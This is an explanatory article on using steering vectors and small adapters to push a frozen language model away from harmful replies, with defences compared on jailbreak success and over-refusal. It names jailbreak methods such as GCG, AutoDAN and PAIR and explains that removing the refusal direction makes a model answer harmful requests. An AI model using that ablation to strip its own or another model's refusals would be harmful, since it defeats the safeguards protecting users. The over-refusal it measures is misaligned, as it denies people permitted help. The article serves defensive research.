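# Steering a language model's hidden states away from harmful output with small adapters

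## Hidden states, steering and adapters

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside the model as it writes. The model's own parameters, the billions of values it acquired in training, stay the same, so researchers call the model *frozen*. A developer either adds a fixed vector at some point in the computation or trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that changes what the frozen model computes. In safety work, the aim is to steer replies away from harmful content while the model still answers ordinary questions well. Researchers have tested this mostly on open models of up to about nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

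### From tokens to hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models covered here are transformers that produce text from left to right, one token at a time. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each made up of an attention part and a feed-forward network. The vector for one token at one layer is called the *hidden state*, or activation. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

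A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the *residual stream*: at any height in the stack it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the two additions are

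$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where MLP is the feed-forward network. Whatever enters the sum stays in it unless a later layer adds the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly this. For steering, the additive structure is the whole opportunity. A developer who adds a vector to the residual stream performs the same operation that every layer performs anyway, and the later layers take the result as their input.

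The formula also shows how one token can influence another. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, while attention takes in the hidden states of the current token and all the preceding ones; *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) accordingly treats the residual stream as the only channel across layers and positions. An attention head computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the hidden state of each available token $j$, and a query $q$ from the current one. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

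$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

with $d_k$ the length of the key vectors.

Suppose someone changes the hidden state of the fifth token as it leaves layer 10. The change carries through layers 11, 12 and so on at that position. It also reaches later tokens through attention. At layer 11 the fifth token has a different key, which changes how much weight it gets in each later token's average, and a different value, which changes what it contributes to that average. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes this spread as vertical through the layers and horizontal into future tokens. If the change also leads the model to choose a different word, that word becomes context for everything that follows.

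One altered hidden state enters the computation of every later token, but its effect may be small because an attention head may give the altered position almost no weight. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested the size of the effect on four models and five tasks by steering only a short span that began at the last token of the prompt. Steering this span, which was sometimes a single token, often kept much of the control over behaviour that steering throughout the reply gives.

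### Adding a direction

The basic operation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ is a fixed direction, the *steering vector*, and $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*, a number that an operator can change without retraining anything. Real hidden states have hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, but two are enough to see what happens. Let $h = (2, 1)$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 1.5$. Then $\alpha v = (0.9, 1.2)$ and $h' = (2.9, 2.2)$.

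Since $v$ has length 1, the hidden state's projection onto $v$ is their dot product. Steering raises this from $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$ to $2.9 \times 0.6 + 2.2 \times 0.8 = 3.5$, an increase of exactly $\alpha$. The component at right angles to $v$, along $(-0.8, 0.6)$, stays at $-1.0$. If $v$ represented one concept and nothing else, steering would strengthen that concept without changing the rest of the hidden state.

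That condition is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) base their case for steering on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough to work with. They trace steering to work that predates large language models. Researchers working on image generators changed facial expressions by moving a point along a direction in the model's internal space. In 2017, others found a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose value could be fixed to set the mood of the generated text. In 2023, Turner and colleagues computed steering vectors for language models by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting one, such as "Hate" from "Love". Later methods averaged over many such pairs.

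### The refusal direction

Safety-trained chat models refuse many harmful requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls this behaviour. They found it by running the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, recording the hidden state at one chosen layer and token position, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average. The result, usually rescaled to length 1, is the *refusal direction*. Adding it to the hidden states makes the model refuse even harmless requests. The model answers harmful requests when the direction is removed, which means subtracting each hidden state's projection on it. In the toy example, removal turns $(2, 1)$ into $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection on $v$ is zero.

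Computing a refusal direction takes very little data. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts of each kind, as does the public code of Arditi and colleagues. The steering strength $\alpha$ has no natural unit. Joad and colleagues set it to 100 for one model, 2.5 for another and 15 for a third, so a value from one paper has to be recalibrated before it is used in another setting. The term "refusal direction" also does not always refer to the same vector. *Guiding Giants* (Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar, 2025) builds its refusal direction from the model's stored vectors for refusing and answering words, without any harmful or harmless prompts.

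Later research has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a hidden state can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. This second result is encouraging for anyone designing a defence, because it suggests that a detectable sign of harm often remains in the hidden states when the model fails to refuse.

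### Why one fixed vector is blunt

The term $\alpha v$ does not depend on $h$, so steering adds the same vector to a request for a bomb recipe as to a request for a bread recipe. Suppose, in the toy model, that refusal begins once the projection on $v$ passes 2.5. The hidden state $(2, 1)$ from above belongs to a harmful request and has projection 2.0, so the model answers it. A harmless question with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a process on a Linux machine, has hidden state $(1.5, 1.5)$ and projection 2.1. The model refuses the harmful request only at strengths above 0.5, but it refuses the harmless question at any strength above 0.4. Because a fixed vector shifts all projections equally, it cannot change the order of inputs along $v$ and only has the effect of lowering the refusal threshold.

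A real model is not a threshold on a single number, but the measurements of Joad and colleagues look much like this picture. They computed eleven refusal directions from different kinds of request, such as hate speech, crime, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities, and steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along each. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction), but steering along them had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. On Gemma-2-9B, every direction raised the refusal rate above 90% on both harmful and harmless prompts, and most directions did the same on the other two models. The manner of refusing varied, from terse confusion to legal warnings.

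Joad and colleagues chose their test prompts so that the unsteered models refused exactly half of the harmful and half of the harmless ones. The starting refusal rate of 50% therefore reflects their selection rather than the models' ordinary behavior. High steering strengths raised the rate on harmless prompts to nearly 100%, meaning that the models refused almost all the harmless prompts they had previously answered. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, calibrated a refusal vector to a milder setting, which increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. How much steering increases these refusals therefore depends on its strength, $\alpha$.

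Besides making a model refuse too much, adding a constant vector at every step can damage the text. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) gives the example of a model that kept repeating the word "Since". The obvious fix is to make the intervention depend on the input. This can be done with a gate, a function of the hidden state that sets how strongly to intervene, or with an adapter that learns how to respond to each input.

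### Adapters and LoRA

In 2019 Houlsby and colleagues inserted small modules between the layers of a frozen transformer and trained only those modules. In 2021 Hu and colleagues introduced *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns an update $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The model then computes with $W + BA$.

Training $B$ and $A$ takes fewer parameters because both matrices are thin. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries. With rank 4, $B$ is 4,000 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 4,000, so together they have 32,000 trainable numbers, or 0.2% as many as the original matrix.

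LoRA is closely related to steering, although it changes weights rather than activations. If a matrix $W$ outputs straight into the residual stream, it adds $Wx$ for an input $x$ without LoRA and $Wx + BAx$ with it. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so the extra term is $(a \cdot x)\,b$, a fixed direction multiplied by a number that depends on the input. This is a steering vector whose strength, and even sign, vary from token to token. Higher ranks add more directions. An operator can also multiply the adapter by a steering strength $\alpha$, giving $W + \alpha BA$, and adjust it while the model is in use. Ostermann and colleagues classify LoRA as a weight-based method, while Lowet and Kurzeja train LoRAs and steering vectors side by side for the same job. Grouping the two together seems more useful for defence.

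### Prompts, retraining and classifiers

The alternative that takes the fewest resources is a *system prompt*, instructions that the operator places before the conversation. It also changes hidden states, but only through attention to its words, and it has no strength setting. Zhu and Zhu prove, under restrictive assumptions, that changing one token's hidden state can exactly reproduce an added prompt token's effect on an attention head's output, but they do not extend the proof to a full model. Prompts often match or beat fixed steering vectors, but they become less effective as the text after them grows. When Lowet and Kurzeja put long stretches of Project Gutenberg text between the system prompt and an attack, the prompt's protection faded until the model did worse than with no prompt, while interventions at every token remained effective.

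Full fine-tuning retrains all of a model's parameters. It suits a change that should be permanent and general, but it takes far more computing than training an adapter and can erase skills the model already had. It is also hard to undo, whereas an operator can switch an adapter off.

A safety classifier scores the input or the output and halts the exchange when the score is too high, without changing the computation that produces the reply. Steering is more graded, so the operator could raise $\alpha$ for a suspicious session and let the conversation continue. All of this requires the defender to run the model, since someone who holds the files can leave the adapter out.

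### Jailbreaks and the two error rates

A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request. Some jailbreaks rephrase the request in the past tense or hide it in computer code, and others build up to it over several turns of conversation. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful answer. This rate depends on what counts as a harmful answer and on whether it is calculated per attempt or per request. Lowet and Kurzeja had a second model grade each reply and counted only those above 0.5 on a scale that rewards specific and convincing content, so that vague or useless replies did not count as successes. If an attacker tries 20 variants of each of 10 requests, and one variant works for each of 4 requests, the rate is 2% per attempt and 40% per request.

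*Over-refusal is* the refusal of a harmless request. A defence that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%. The over-refusal rate also depends on how replies are scored. Joad and colleagues classify each reply as refusal or compliance, whereas Lowet and Kurzeja count a partial refusal as half a refusal. If a model gives 6 full and 8 partial refusals to 100 harmless prompts, the half-point method gives a rate of 10%, while the two-way classification gives between 6% and 14%, depending on how many partial refusals are classified as refusals.

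### Trajectories, and when to intervene

A model's *trajectory* is the sequence of hidden states it passes through as it generates a reply. Ostermann and colleagues compare it to a path through a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the ground, a prompt moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

A designer has to decide which tokens to steer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four options from earlier research: all prompt tokens, only the last prompt token, all output tokens, or all tokens. The effect of a given steering strength depends on this choice. In the paper's experiments on a Llama model, the largest multiplier was 80 for the last prompt token alone and 3 for all tokens.

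Methods also differ in when they compute the steering strength. Hegazy and colleagues' controller, a small network, computes the strength once from the hidden states of the last prompt token and applies it at every later step of the reply. In one of Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters, a gate recomputes the strength from the current hidden state at every token. If a reply begins innocently and turns harmful halfway through, the gate can raise the strength at that point, provided the hidden state contains a signal the gate has learned to detect, whereas the controller's strength stays fixed.

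## Choosing the form of the adapter

Most trained adapters for steering take one of four forms. Three change the hidden state, each with more freedom than the last. The fourth changes only the scores from which the model picks its next token. The form determines the adapter's size, how much computation it takes to run, and how easily an operator can adjust it for a single conversation.

### One direction with a gate

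The smallest step up from a fixed steering vector is a fixed direction whose strength depends on the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,v.$$

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The vector $w$ and the number $b$ make up the gate, $v$ is the direction the adapter adds, and training sets all three.

If $w = (1,-1)$ and $b = -0.5$, then for $h = (2,1)$ the gate computes $2 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the adapter adds $0.5\,\alpha v$. For $h = (1,1)$ the result is $-0.5$, which ReLU sets to zero, so the adapter leaves the hidden state unchanged.

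This is enough to solve the toy problem on which the fixed vector failed, where the model refuses when the projection on $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ exceeds 2.5. For the harmless question about killing a process, at $(1.5,1.5)$, the gate stays shut because $1.5 - 1.5 - 0.5 = -0.5$, so no value of $\alpha$ affects it. The projection of the harmful request, at $(2,1)$, rises from 2.0 to $2.0 + 0.5\,\alpha$, so the model refuses it for any $\alpha$ above 1.

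The adapter can measure one property of the hidden state and change another because $w$ and $v$ are different vectors. The ReLU also matters because, without it, the adapter would add $-0.5\,\alpha v$ to the state $(1,1)$, pushing it away from refusal on an input that needed no intervention.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, arrived at this form by measuring how a steering prompt changes hidden states. They ran a model over the same reply twice, once with an instruction in the prompt and once without, and subtracted the hidden states token by token. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A gate can reproduce this variation, but a constant vector cannot. The gate also roughly resembles attention, where a prompt's influence on a token depends on a dot product between a query and a key.

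With a constant vector at one layer and $\alpha$ fixed at 1, four models followed formatting instructions in 11 to 19% of cases, which for three of them was little better than no steering. With a gated vector at one layer, they did so in 55 to 66% of cases. On personality traits such as sycophancy, the single-layer gate added 10 to 12 points to the trait score at equal coherence. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered at every layer, they found that the gated and constant versions scored within a point of each other on the traits, and they suggest that later layers redistribute the constant vector's effect to the appropriate tokens. On the formatting task, the gate still helped three of the four models when every layer was steered, but a designer who steers all layers should expect less benefit from it.

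Lowet and Kurzeja attach one gated direction to the output of every layer of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4.66 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. At each layer $w$ and $v$ have 2,560 entries each and $b$ is one more, which makes 5,121. The whole adapter therefore has

$$5{,}121 \times 32 = 163{,}872$$

parameters. It acts at every token. The gate at layer 12 works on a hidden state that the adapter has already altered at the layers below, so doubling $\alpha$ does not simply double the total effect.

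Gates of this kind can get stuck closed during training. If $w\cdot h + b$ is negative at every token, ReLU outputs zero everywhere and passes back no gradient, so the gate cannot reopen. Lowet and Kurzeja start from $v = 0$, $w = 0$ and $b = 1$, which leaves every gate open while the adapter adds nothing. At the first step only $v$ receives a gradient from the prediction loss, so training begins by learning an ordinary steering vector, and the gate starts to distinguish between tokens afterwards. They also let a small artificial gradient through closed gates. Both they and Heyman and Vandeputte penalise a gate whose outputs over a whole text sum to less than 1. Heyman and Vandeputte switched this penalty off on one benchmark because it lowered their scores, so it needs checking like any other setting.

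One direction per layer is sometimes not enough. For several types of formatting instruction, Heyman and Vandeputte's training barely reduced the gap between the adapter's hidden states and those the prompt produced. They suggest trying edits with more directions next.

### Setting several coordinates at once

Such edits already existed. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation finetuning, introduced

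$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh),$$

where $R$ is an $r \times d$ matrix for hidden states of $d$ numbers. Its $r$ rows are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The product $Rh$ gives the hidden state's current coordinates along those directions, and $Wh + b$ gives $r$ target values that the adapter computes from the same hidden state. The edit subtracts the one from the other and moves the hidden state by the difference. A steering vector pushes by some amount from wherever the hidden state happens to be, whereas ReFT sets the coordinates to chosen values and leaves everything at right angles to them alone.

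With $r = 1$, let $R$ be the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, $W = (2,-1)$ and $b = 0$. The harmful request at $(2,1)$ has coordinate 2.0 and target 3, so it moves to $(2.6, 1.8)$. The harmless question at $(1.5,1.5)$ has coordinate 2.1 and target 1.5, so it moves to $(1.14, 1.02)$, further from refusal. A single linear formula can therefore push two inputs in opposite directions, but it has no equivalent of a shut gate, so it will move almost every hidden state at least a little.

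The formula comes from an experiment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. To test whether certain directions carry a concept, researchers overwrite a hidden state's coordinates along those directions with the coordinates from a different input, then check whether the output changes accordingly. ReFT overwrites them with learned values instead. The same paper defines a variant, DiReFT, which drops the subtraction and the requirement that the directions be at right angles: $h' = h + W_2^\top(W_1 h + b)$. At rank 1, this is the gated form without its ReLU.

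An operator can also scale the edit. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) multiplies the bracket by $\alpha$. The coordinates reach their targets at $\alpha = 1$, move halfway there at 0.5, and overshoot above 1.

One edit of rank $r$ to a hidden state of $d$ numbers takes $2rd + r$ parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats rank 4 as the competitive setting. At that rank, an edit to a hidden state of 2,560 numbers takes 20,484 parameters, and edits at all 32 layers would take 655,488, four times as many as the gated form. In its original use, ReFT was still much smaller than a LoRA. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the rank-limited edits amounted to 0.031% of the model, against 0.826% for the LoRA, and averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense benchmarks, against 74.7%. The LoRA figures came from earlier papers, whose researchers had tuned their own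 set-ups, so some of that gap may come from differences in tuning.

On arithmetic problems that require written-out steps, ReFT fell behind, with 42.6% against 46.9%. *ReFT* plausibly suggests that this is because the method edits only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and those edits have less influence as the reply grows. Editing only the prompt adds no computation once the model has processed it. But this is a weakness in a defence, because a reply that turns harmful late gets no further correction. A designer could apply the same formula to every token, but the added computation would then grow with the length of the text.

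A low-rank edit can still be unsafe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses ReFT to adapt models to ordinary tasks and points out that ReFT's formula does not by itself stop the hidden state from moving along the directions that matter for refusal. An adapter trained for summarising, for example, could weaken refusals as a side effect, and preventing this requires an additional constraint.

### LoRA at the attention output

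LoRA changes weight matrices, and the residual stream has none. The closest place to apply it is the attention output matrix $W_o$, whose result goes straight into the residual stream. A LoRA there shifts the hidden state by $\alpha BAx$, where $x$ is the input of $W_o$. *ReFT* notes in a footnote how similar this is to editing the residual stream, and adds that earlier work found LoRA weaker when applied only to the attention layers than when applied to more of the model.

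The gated vector and ReFT compute their edit from the hidden state $h$, whereas LoRA computes it from $x$, the input of the matrix it modifies. Here $x$ is the combined output of the attention heads, which carries information from the current token and the tokens before it. $A$ maps $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns them into a shift along $r$ directions.

In Qwen3.5-4B only every fourth layer has a matrix of this kind. The other layers use a cheaper variety of attention without it. Lowet and Kurzeja therefore place a LoRA of rank 4 in 8 of the 32 layers. Each of the eight layers has 16 attention heads with outputs of 256 numbers, so $x$ has 4,096 entries. $A$ is then 4 by 4,096 and $B$ is 2,560 by 4, which gives

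$$4 \times (4{,}096 + 2{,}560) = 26{,}624$$

parameters per layer and $26{,}624 \times 8 = 212{,}992$ in all. The two adapters are thus close in size, though they spend their parameters differently: the gated form has one direction at each of 32 layers, the LoRA four directions at each of eight. Both double in size in the version of the defence that subtracts a second adapter. $B$ starts at zero, so this adapter too begins by changing nothing.

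The algebra of a LoRA suggests that it can act as a steering device, with $A$ as a detector and $B$ holding a steering direction. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this interpretation on LoRAs trained for factual accuracy. The researchers averaged $A$'s outputs over good tokens and over bad ones, passed the difference through $B$, and added the resulting vector to the model at various strengths. For a LoRA trained with the paper's token-level method, factuality rose and then fell as the strength went from negative to positive, as one would expect under the steering interpretation. A LoRA from ordinary supervised fine-tuning responded much more weakly. Whether the interpretation holds therefore depends on how the LoRA was trained, and choosing the right matrix is not enough to ensure it.

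Different forms of adapter also learn different directions. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared rank-1 LoRA and rank-1 ReFT adapters trained on the same tasks and the same models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The average cosine similarity between their directions was often around 0.1, and only 0.01 to 0.04 on one task. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01, so the overlap is small but mostly greater than chance. A developer can therefore infer little from one adapter's direction about what another form would learn from the same data.

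The extra freedom of LoRA does not always help either. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on image and video generators. They fitted constant steering vectors and LoRAs on attention outputs, using the same samples and equal numbers of parameters and updates, and detected no advantage for the LoRAs. The experiments did not involve language models or safety, so they justify little more than trying constant steering vectors as a baseline.

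LoRA has a practical advantage over the gated form because an operator can add $\alpha BA$ to $W_o$ once, before deployment, and the model then runs at exactly its original speed. The gated form cannot be merged this way because its ReLU keeps its effect from being a fixed matrix. However, merging sets the same $\alpha$ for every user of that copy of the model, so an operator who wants to raise $\alpha$ for one suspicious session has to keep the LoRA separate.

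### A side network that changes only the scores

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, took a different route at Apple. Their base model processes the text exactly as it would alone. A second, much smaller network runs beside it, takes in the base model's hidden states, and computes its own score for every token in the vocabulary. The next token comes from a mixture of the two sets of scores:

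$$\text{softmax}\big[\lambda z_b + (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{DSA}}\big],$$

where $z_b$ are the base model's scores, $z_{\text{DSA}}$ are the adapter's, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ means more of the base model: at $\lambda = 1$ the adapter has no influence, and at 0 it decides alone. The scale therefore runs opposite to $\alpha$.

Suppose only two first words are possible. The base model gives "Sure" a score of 3 and "Sorry" a score of 1, and the adapter gives them 0 and 4. At $\lambda = 1$, the probability of "Sorry" is 0.12. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixed scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and the probability is 0.73. At $\lambda = 0$, it is 0.98.

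Krishna and colleagues used the same idea to build three safety classifiers. The simplest is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the values in one layer's hidden state. The next is a chain of small feed-forward layers, each taking in the hidden state of the corresponding base model layer. The largest, which they call a ladder side network, is a small transformer that connects to the base model at every layer and has vectors one sixteenth as wide. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the linear probe adds almost no computation, the chain adds 0.18%, and the ladder adds 0.77%.

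AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one. For unsafe prompts the three classifiers reached AUCs of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93, and a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, which doubles the computation, reached 0.90. For spotting invented content in summaries, the ladder reached 0.88, the linear probe 0.83, and a separate classifier of the ladder's size 0.61. With Mistral-7B as the base, the linear probe dropped to 0.62 on the summaries but still reached 0.89 on unsafe prompts. A linear measurement seems to be nearly enough for recognising a harmful request, though not for subtler judgements. This favours the gated form, whose gate is a linear probe followed by a ReLU.

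Generating text was harder for a side network than classifying it. Krishna and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training, and trained each adapter on human preferences between replies. The plain ladder network produced poor answers, so they built two more architectures. One is an improved ladder that learns a correction to the base model's scores and takes in the hidden states through attention. The other copies the base model's last two layers and trains LoRAs in the copies. The copied layers start with the base model's full fluency but increase computation by 6.3%.

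Finally, they used the ladder classifier to switch an adapter on and off. If the classifier judges the prompt safe, $\lambda$ is 1 and the user gets the unmodified base model. Otherwise, $\lambda$ drops to a value the operator has chosen. The table gives the results on StrongREJECT, which scores how useful a reply is to someone with a harmful request, and MT-Bench, which scores the quality of ordinary conversation. The unadapted model scored 0.58 on StrongREJECT and 7.07 on MT-Bench.

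| Method | Fall in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on the whole model | 93% | 90% | none |
| Improved ladder, no switch ($\lambda = 0.4$) | 45% | 91% | under 1% |
| Improved ladder with switch ($\lambda = 0$) | 93% | 98% | under 2% |
| Copied layers, no switch ($\lambda = 0$) | 86% | 92% | about 6% |
| Copied layers with switch ($\lambda = 0$) | 81% | 100% | under 8% |

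Adding the switch to the copied layers recovers all the lost conversational quality and gives up a little safety, presumably because the classifier misses some harmful prompts, which then go to the undefended base model. Part of the improved ladder's 93% may come from bad writing rather than refusal, because StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful text of any kind. The switch sends every flagged prompt to that adapter at $\lambda = 0$, and without the switch its conversation scores fell quickly once $\lambda$ went below 0.4. On JailbreakBench, the ladder with its switch raised the share of safe replies from 15% to 74%, compared with 66% for the LoRA and 55% for the copied layers with their switch. Both tests used fixed lists of harmful requests, so neither shows how the design would fare against an attacker who adapts.

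### What it means to leave the hidden states untouched

If the classifier recognises a prompt as harmless, the design guarantees that it gets exactly the base model's answer. A hidden-state adapter gives this guarantee only if its gates are shut at every layer and every token. The reply, the classifier and the adapter all use the same pass through the base model, and developers can retrain the base model, the classifier or the adapter without changing the other two.

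Krishna and colleagues claim two further advantages, both of which seem smaller than they suggest. They argue that if a method alters activations, a classifier that relies on normal activations needs a separate pass. But an adapter that acts only from layer 20 upwards leaves the layers below it intact, and a classifier can use those. They also say that varying the strength of a LoRA means running the aligned and unaligned models side by side, which doubles the compute. This is true if one mixes the two models' output scores, but Lowet and Kurzeja multiply the LoRA itself by $\alpha$, which takes a single pass.

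This design loses the base model's help with wording. A small push to a hidden state can set off a long, fluent and sensible refusal that the base model can already write, whereas a side network has to produce the wording itself. Its correction reaches the base model only through its influence on which tokens are chosen. That explains why the ladder needs so many more parameters. It has around 25 million for a 7-billion-parameter model, roughly a hundred times as large a share of its base as the gated form has in Lowet and Kurzeja's model, and its text was still worse than a LoRA's.

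### Running cost, and what speaks for each form

A language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, and so does an adapter that acts at every token. The gated form therefore adds 0.0035% to the computation of Qwen3.5-4B, and the unmerged LoRA adds 0.0046%. The real delays will be proportionally larger, because hardware handles many tiny operations inefficiently. Krishna and colleagues' ladder classifier adds 0.77% to the arithmetic but about 5% to the measured time, and their copied layers add 6.3% to the arithmetic and about 7% to the time. They had not optimised their code for speed. Even so, running time is no reason to prefer one hidden-state form over another.

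Direct comparisons of effectiveness are scarce and hard to interpret. On AxBench, which scores steering towards 500 different concepts from 0 to 2, Heyman and Vandeputte's gated adapter at all layers of Gemma-2-9B scored 1.120. The best earlier results for ReFT and LoRA were 0.757 and 0.631. The gated adapter is the smallest of these forms, but it also had a different training objective, which was to imitate a prompt's effect on hidden states. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained it instead to predict the text of the steered replies, its score fell to 0.827, and on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma it did worse than a constant vector trained in the same way (0.690 against 0.792). The training objective seems to matter at least as much as the form.

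The gated direction is a sensible default for a defender who wants to adjust the strength per session. It can leave a token's hidden state unchanged, and it is easy to inspect because it produces only one number per layer for each token. LoRA suits an operator who wants the same protection for every user without extra computation at run time, or who already has software for serving LoRAs. LoRA may also defend better. Against multi-turn attacks, Lowet and Kurzeja's LoRA had a better trade-off than refusal steering at every strength, while their gated form did so only at $\alpha$ of 1 or more. However, Ostermann and colleagues rate LoRA below steering for specificity, meaning that it affects unrelated behaviour more, and note that several LoRAs do not combine cleanly. Their ratings summarise separate studies, not a direct test.

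ReFT makes most sense when one direction has not been enough, or when the adapter should act on the prompt and add no computation during generation. The side network suits operators who must be able to promise that ordinary answers will stay unchanged, and who want a classifier anyway. It takes substantial time to train. Krishna and colleagues spent about a day on eight large GPUs to give the improved ladder basic fluency, and another 15 to 25 hours on the safety training of each adapter.

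## Choosing what the adapter learns from

An adapter's training data and loss determine what it learns, within the limits set by its form. Adapters trained on known jailbreaks, the obvious data for a defence, tend to miss new ones, so researchers have tried several other training signals.

### Harmful prompts against harmless ones

Computing a refusal direction takes two sets of prompts and some searching, but no gradient training. Lowet and Kurzeja computed one as a baseline, using the method of Arditi and colleagues. They took the difference between the average hidden states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at each of 32 layers and nine token positions, which gave 288 candidate vectors. They then tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind, checking whether adding a candidate caused refusals, whether removing it prevented them, and how much it disturbed the model's predictions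 on harmless prompts. Twenty-three candidates passed their filters, and they kept the one whose removal suppressed refusals most.

A vector like this separates requests the model already refuses from requests it already answers. A successful jailbreak fits neither group because it is a harmful request that the model answers. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained LoRAs and steering vectors directly on jailbreaks, contrasting successful ones with harmful requests that had failed. They gave up this approach after the trained LoRAs and vectors generalised poorly to unseen jailbreaks.

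They publish no figures for that failure, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar one in *Steering Beyond the Support*. They used AlphaSteer, an earlier method that learns to push harmful inputs towards refusal while leaving harmless hidden states roughly unchanged. When they trained it for Mistral-7B on a single attack, GCG, the StrongREJECT score for GCG fell from 63 to 9 out of 100. The average for five other attacks was 32, compared with 59 for the undefended model, so training on a known attack partly carried over to new ones but left more than half of the harm in place. Adding a second attack, AutoDAN, to the training data cut the AutoDAN score from 36 to 2. The score for PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, only fell from 38 to 37, and it stayed above 35 until the training data included PAIR.

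### Simulated jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues responded by inventing hidden states that a jailbreak might produce and training on those. Their adapter is a small neural network that computes a single number $f(h)$ from a hidden state $h$. Training makes this number high for hidden states that lead to refusal and lower for all others, so $f$ resembles a landscape with refusal on the high ground. Steering moves the hidden state uphill in small steps:

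$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big),$$

where the gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest and $\eta$ is the step size. Chen and colleagues take 20 steps at one token position, the last or the third from last.

The simpler forms of steering are special cases of a single gradient step on $f$. If $f(h) = v\cdot h$, the gradient is $v$ everywhere, which gives a fixed steering vector. If $f(h) = \tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot h+b)^2$, the gradient is $\text{ReLU}(w\cdot h+b)\,w$, a gated direction that uses $w$ both to detect and to steer. If $f$ is a neural network, the gradient can point in a different direction in every region, but the adapter is much larger. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the network has more than 10 million parameters, about sixty times as many as Lowet and Kurzeja's gated adapter.

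With Chen and colleagues' weights filled in, the loss for $f$ is

$$-\big(\mathbb E[f(h_r)]-\mathbb E[f(h_-)]\big) + 100\,\mathbb E\big[\text{ReLU}(\|\nabla f\|-1)\big] + 100\,\mathbb E\|\nabla f(h_b)\|^2 - \mathbb E\|\nabla f(h_j)\|^2 .$$

Here $h_r$ are hidden states of harmful requests that the model refuses, $h_b$ are hidden states of harmless requests, $h_j$ are simulated jailbroken states, and $h_-$ covers both $h_b$ and $h_j$. The opening difference trains $f$ to be higher at refusals than at the other states. Training could widen that gap by multiplying $f$ by a large number, so the next term penalises slopes above 1. The term in $h_b$ flattens $f$ around harmless requests, where steering should do nothing, and the term in $h_j$ makes $f$ steep around jailbroken states.

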